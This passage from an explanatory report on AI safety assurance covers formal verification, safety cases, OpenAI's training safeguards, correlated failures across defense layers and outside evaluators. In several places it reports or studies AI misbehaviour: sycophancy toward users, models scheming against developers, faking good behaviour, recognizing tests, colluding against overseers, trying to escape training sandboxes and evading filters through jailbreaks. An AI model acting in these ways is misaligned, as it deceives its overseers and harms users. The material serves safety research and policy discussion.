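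- In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified program.

At three dollars a line, verifying a program as long as seL4 would cost about $30,000, far less than 20 years of salaries. A kernel may be harder to verify than cryptographic code, so this is only a rough estimate of how much costs have fallen.

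Specifications have not become easier to produce in the same way, because Lean cannot check whether a specification expresses what people want. DeepMind's team concludes in its paper, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Mathematicians often don't have this problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all, but mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis meant, so they only needed to know that the proof was valid. Signal's code had no such agreed statement, and DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications.

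Experts can get a specification wrong even in cryptography, where people have unusually precise ideas of what they want. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a verified cryptographic library, though the firm is in a public dispute with the library's developers. Two of the bugs were in the mathematical specification, so a correct proof would only have shown that the program reproduced the mistakes. A specification can also leave something out. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) carried out what they call the first formal analysis of all the features of the Double Ratchet, the part of Signal's protocol that keeps changing the keys. They included messages that arrive out of order, and they found three attacks.

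AI can help draft specifications, as it did for Signal. But if it wrote both the goals and the proofs without human review, it could prove millions of lines about the wrong goal. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired this would be like letting the AI take exams it had written itself.

### Which rules developers could prove

The Signal project did not involve verifying an AI system, but the same methods can apply to the software around one. Anna's gate needs only two rules, so people could review its specification in an afternoon. Developers could write similar rules for other actions, and each would leave something uncovered:

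| Rule that a program outside the model enforces | Harm the rule would still allow |
|---|---|
| The assistant never spends more than $500 a day | It pays $500 to a fraudster |
| It never deletes a file without a person's approval | The person approves without reading the request |
| It connects only to listed websites | It posts something false on a listed website |
| No answer reaches the user until a filter has approved it | The filter approves a dangerous answer |

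A proof of the last rule could have ruled out the software fault that let part of a harmful answer through during Anthropic's early bounty, but it couldn't show that the classifier recognizes every harmful answer.

As Metz notes in *The New York Times*, designers also can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. A company may prove all four rules and then discover that it needed a fifth. Chaudhuri said in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* that there was "a long distance to go" before such methods could cover all the world's software. Cybersecurity is still a sensible place to start, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has also moved toward it.

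### Harm in the conversation itself

All these rules restrict actions that a program can recognize without interpreting their meaning. When a chatbot explains how to make nerve gas, it sends text to the user who asked, just as it does when it explains how vaccines work. A proof that answers go only to the user who asked would not prevent the chatbot from giving that user the recipe.

Anna's gate works because the salary list is in a file that someone has marked private. But a chatbot can put together a dangerous answer from things it learned in training, and nobody has labeled the dangerous parts. If the developer treated all of that knowledge as private, the chatbot couldn't answer anyone.

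The same is true of the flattery in GPT-4o and of the models that encouraged a simulated user's delusions. The harm came from what the models wrote to the person they were supposed to be helping. Developers still depend on training, filters and tests to guard against such harm.

Nor can a gate restrain people who download a model's published weights and run it without one.

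## How do developers argue for release without a proof?

A developer can't yet prove that a chatbot's answers will be harmless, so to justify a release it has to combine proofs about small parts of the system with test results and expert judgment. One way to do this is to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, according to the 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*.

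Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, that a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Companies' system cards contain plenty of evidence, but critics complain that they often leave out the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context", so a case for a chatbot that only writes text would not cover the same model with access to the internet.

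### A small safety case for a chatbot

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that must not help anyone build a chemical weapon. Its top claim is that during six months of public use, with the current model and filters, the chatbot is very unlikely to make possible an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The company divides this into smaller claims that it can support separately:

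| Claim | Evidence | Rests mainly on | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer reaches a user until the filter has approved it | A machine-checked proof about the program that delivers answers | Proof | The company may have configured its servers differently from what the proof assumes |
| Few of the people who try will get a usable recipe | Experts and programs attack the finished product, knowing its defenses | Tests | Someone may invent an attack that the testers didn't think of |
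| Few people who get a recipe could use it to build a weapon | Volunteers try a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without the chatbot | Tests, plus judgment that the tasks are similar | A skilled chemist may lack only one fact |
| Few people will try | Crime reports and records of past misuse | Judgment | The records omit people whom nobody caught |
| The company will find and block new jailbreaks within days | Records of earlier repairs | Judgment | The next jailbreak may be harder to notice |
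| The chatbot can't contribute to an attack in any other way | Outside experts look for gaps in this list | Judgment | The experts may all miss the same gap |

An example with invented numbers shows how these claims depend on one another. Suppose 200 people try, 5% of them get a usable recipe, and 2% of those build a weapon they could not have built otherwise. Ten people would get a recipe, and the chance that at least one of them builds a weapon is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). That is too high to call "very unlikely", although 5% and 2% both sound small. To reduce the risk to one in 1,000, the company would have to make one of the three figures about 200 times smaller.

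The estimate of 200 people comes from judgment, and the risk rises almost in proportion to it. No number of test prompts would correct a mistake in that estimate. The proof matters because the 5% figure from the tests would no longer apply if answers could bypass the filter.

Researchers broadly agree that different harms call for different evidence. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, they drew up shared research priorities, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. For weapons, they want trials that measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For effects on mental health, they recommend real-world trials and a cautious, gradual release, as with new medicines. They see monitoring after release as a way to detect coordinated misuse and identify vulnerable users.

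They also separate deciding what a system should do from verifying that it does so. They want evaluations that still work when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which means they don't think researchers can rely on the existing ones for such models. Because misuse and malfunctions have kept growing, they added society's readiness for failures as a separate priority. A company could reflect this in its safety case by describing what hospitals and police would do in an attack.

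### When a case fails, and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a review with three roles. The writer sends the safety case to a red team, which attacks the argument instead of the chatbot. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Staff can use the case again after release, for example to check whether it already allowed for a jailbreak that has appeared on social media and whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

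In the example above, one successful jailbreak would not refute the claim that few people get a recipe. But if a program could easily produce such jailbreaks for anyone, the claim would be false and the company could no longer rely on the safety case. The same would happen if the company opened a new service that bypassed the filter. A safety case can therefore fail before anyone gets hurt, and six months without an attack would not show that the argument was sound.

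The UK institute, AISI, has mostly used safety cases as a research method. It explained that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of ability were enough to rule them out. That argument stops working once a model has the abilities, so AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. One sketch, written with the research group GovAI, argues that a model can't do serious harm by hacking because it fails at tasks that represent the steps of an attack. Another, written with Redwood Research, argues that a company's controls would stop a model from stealing data. In this second sketch, a team playing the model tries to defeat a team playing the defenders.

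These sketches are still far from arguments a company could rely on. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketches one about models that secretly pursue their own aims, but says the sketch lacks crucial details. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to write a "full and correct" safety case for the most advanced systems. They don't know how best to state the top claim or measure confidence in each argument.

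*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that asking a company to argue that its product is safe may also encourage it to look for reassuring evidence. A hostile red team should help, provided its members lose nothing by saying no. Joshua Clymer, quoted in the same post, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. For example, thinking about them made him notice the problem of faults too rare to appear in tests.

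In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The top claim in the chatbot example has this fault, because "very unlikely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

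### What OpenAI proposed for training

Many recent incidents happened during training or testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

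The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, describe the main proposals:

- **Technical safeguards.** Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognizes tests. The programs that grade its work would not see its written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its plans. Developers would also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the restricted environments meant to contain it.
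- **Rules for staff.** People who disagreed with a training run would put their reasons in writing, and developers would list the risks that remained.
- **Investigations.** After an incident, developers would look for its cause and publish what they found.

Under proposals described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, training would pause automatically. The automatic pause is one of the easier proposals to check, since it depends on elapsed time and not on anyone's view of the model. The veto works only if managers are willing to use it against colleagues who want to continue.

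Mowshowitz thinks the full set of measures would be "miles ahead of where we are today", but he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that OpenAI lists individual risks and measures. A developer could complete every item without explaining why the items are enough, which a safety case is supposed to do. He also wants a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give developers more failures to learn from before one did damage.

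By November, OpenAI was using safety cases itself. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing releases. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the training system. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's trained behavior after release.

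### When every layer has the same hole

OpenAI's layers of protection help much less if they share a weakness. Three layers that each miss 1% of attacks will together let through one attack in a million if they fail independently, but one in a hundred if they all miss the same attacks.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three layers, while their other failures are independent. Each layer still misses 1% of attacks, but about one in 1,000 now gets past all three, roughly a thousand times as many as if all their failures were independent. An attacker who finds the trick can also keep using it until the developer notices.

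Developers can check whether two layers of defense share a weakness by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If each layer misses 100 out of 10,000 attacks and the failures are independent, developers would expect about one attack to get past both. Finding 30 such attacks would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. But this test reveals only overlaps among the attacks they tried.

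Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Human feedback and AI feedback train a model on ratings from people or from another AI.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
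- In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai considered each method against seven conditions that might make it fail. They reasoned from existing research and ran no experiments. Their table gives these results:

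| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
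| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes behavior worse in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| The model applies its safety training wrongly in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

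Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three would therefore protect a developer much less than three methods with separate weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness the table clearly lists for both is wrong generalization, but nobody knows whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies therefore have little reason to build it, though Dung and Mai suggest that governments might.

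The study is a useful list of overlaps to investigate, but it doesn't show how often two methods would fail together, because the table records only whether a method might fail. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or to cooperation between AIs, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and adversarial testing, so the study offers little evidence on whether a separate filter would catch problems that training left in the model.

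### What licensed industries have

Aircraft and reactor makers also use layers of safeguards and write safety cases, but they can draw on numerical targets, established design rules, long operating records and independent regulators, which AI developers have only in part.

The aircraft software that Butler and Finelli considered was allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. No comparable target is in general use for chatbots. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would restrict a model's capability rather than set a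 maximum rate of harm. The Greek news site InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Design rules for AI are at an early stage. OpenAI expects its training guidelines to change as it learns more. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but its first rules would not be based on decades of accidents and repairs, as aircraft rules are.

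Chatbots have less time than aircraft to build up an operating history, because they are replaced sooner. An aircraft model can stay in service for decades, while OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month. A popular chatbot does build up use quickly, with perhaps a billion conversations in a week, but some failures can go unnoticed. It could help a poisoner without anyone finding out, whereas investigators nearly always learn of a plane crash.

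Independent review is where AI developers have recently made the most progress, though it still falls well short of licensing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four outside groups, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

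1. Training did not reward such behavior.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence for claims 2 and 3 depends heavily on claim 4, because finding no such behavior means little if OpenAI would not have recognized it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may say how the removals affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Unlike an aviation regulator, which can keep an aircraft on the ground, Apollo can only publish its findings and leave the decision to OpenAI.
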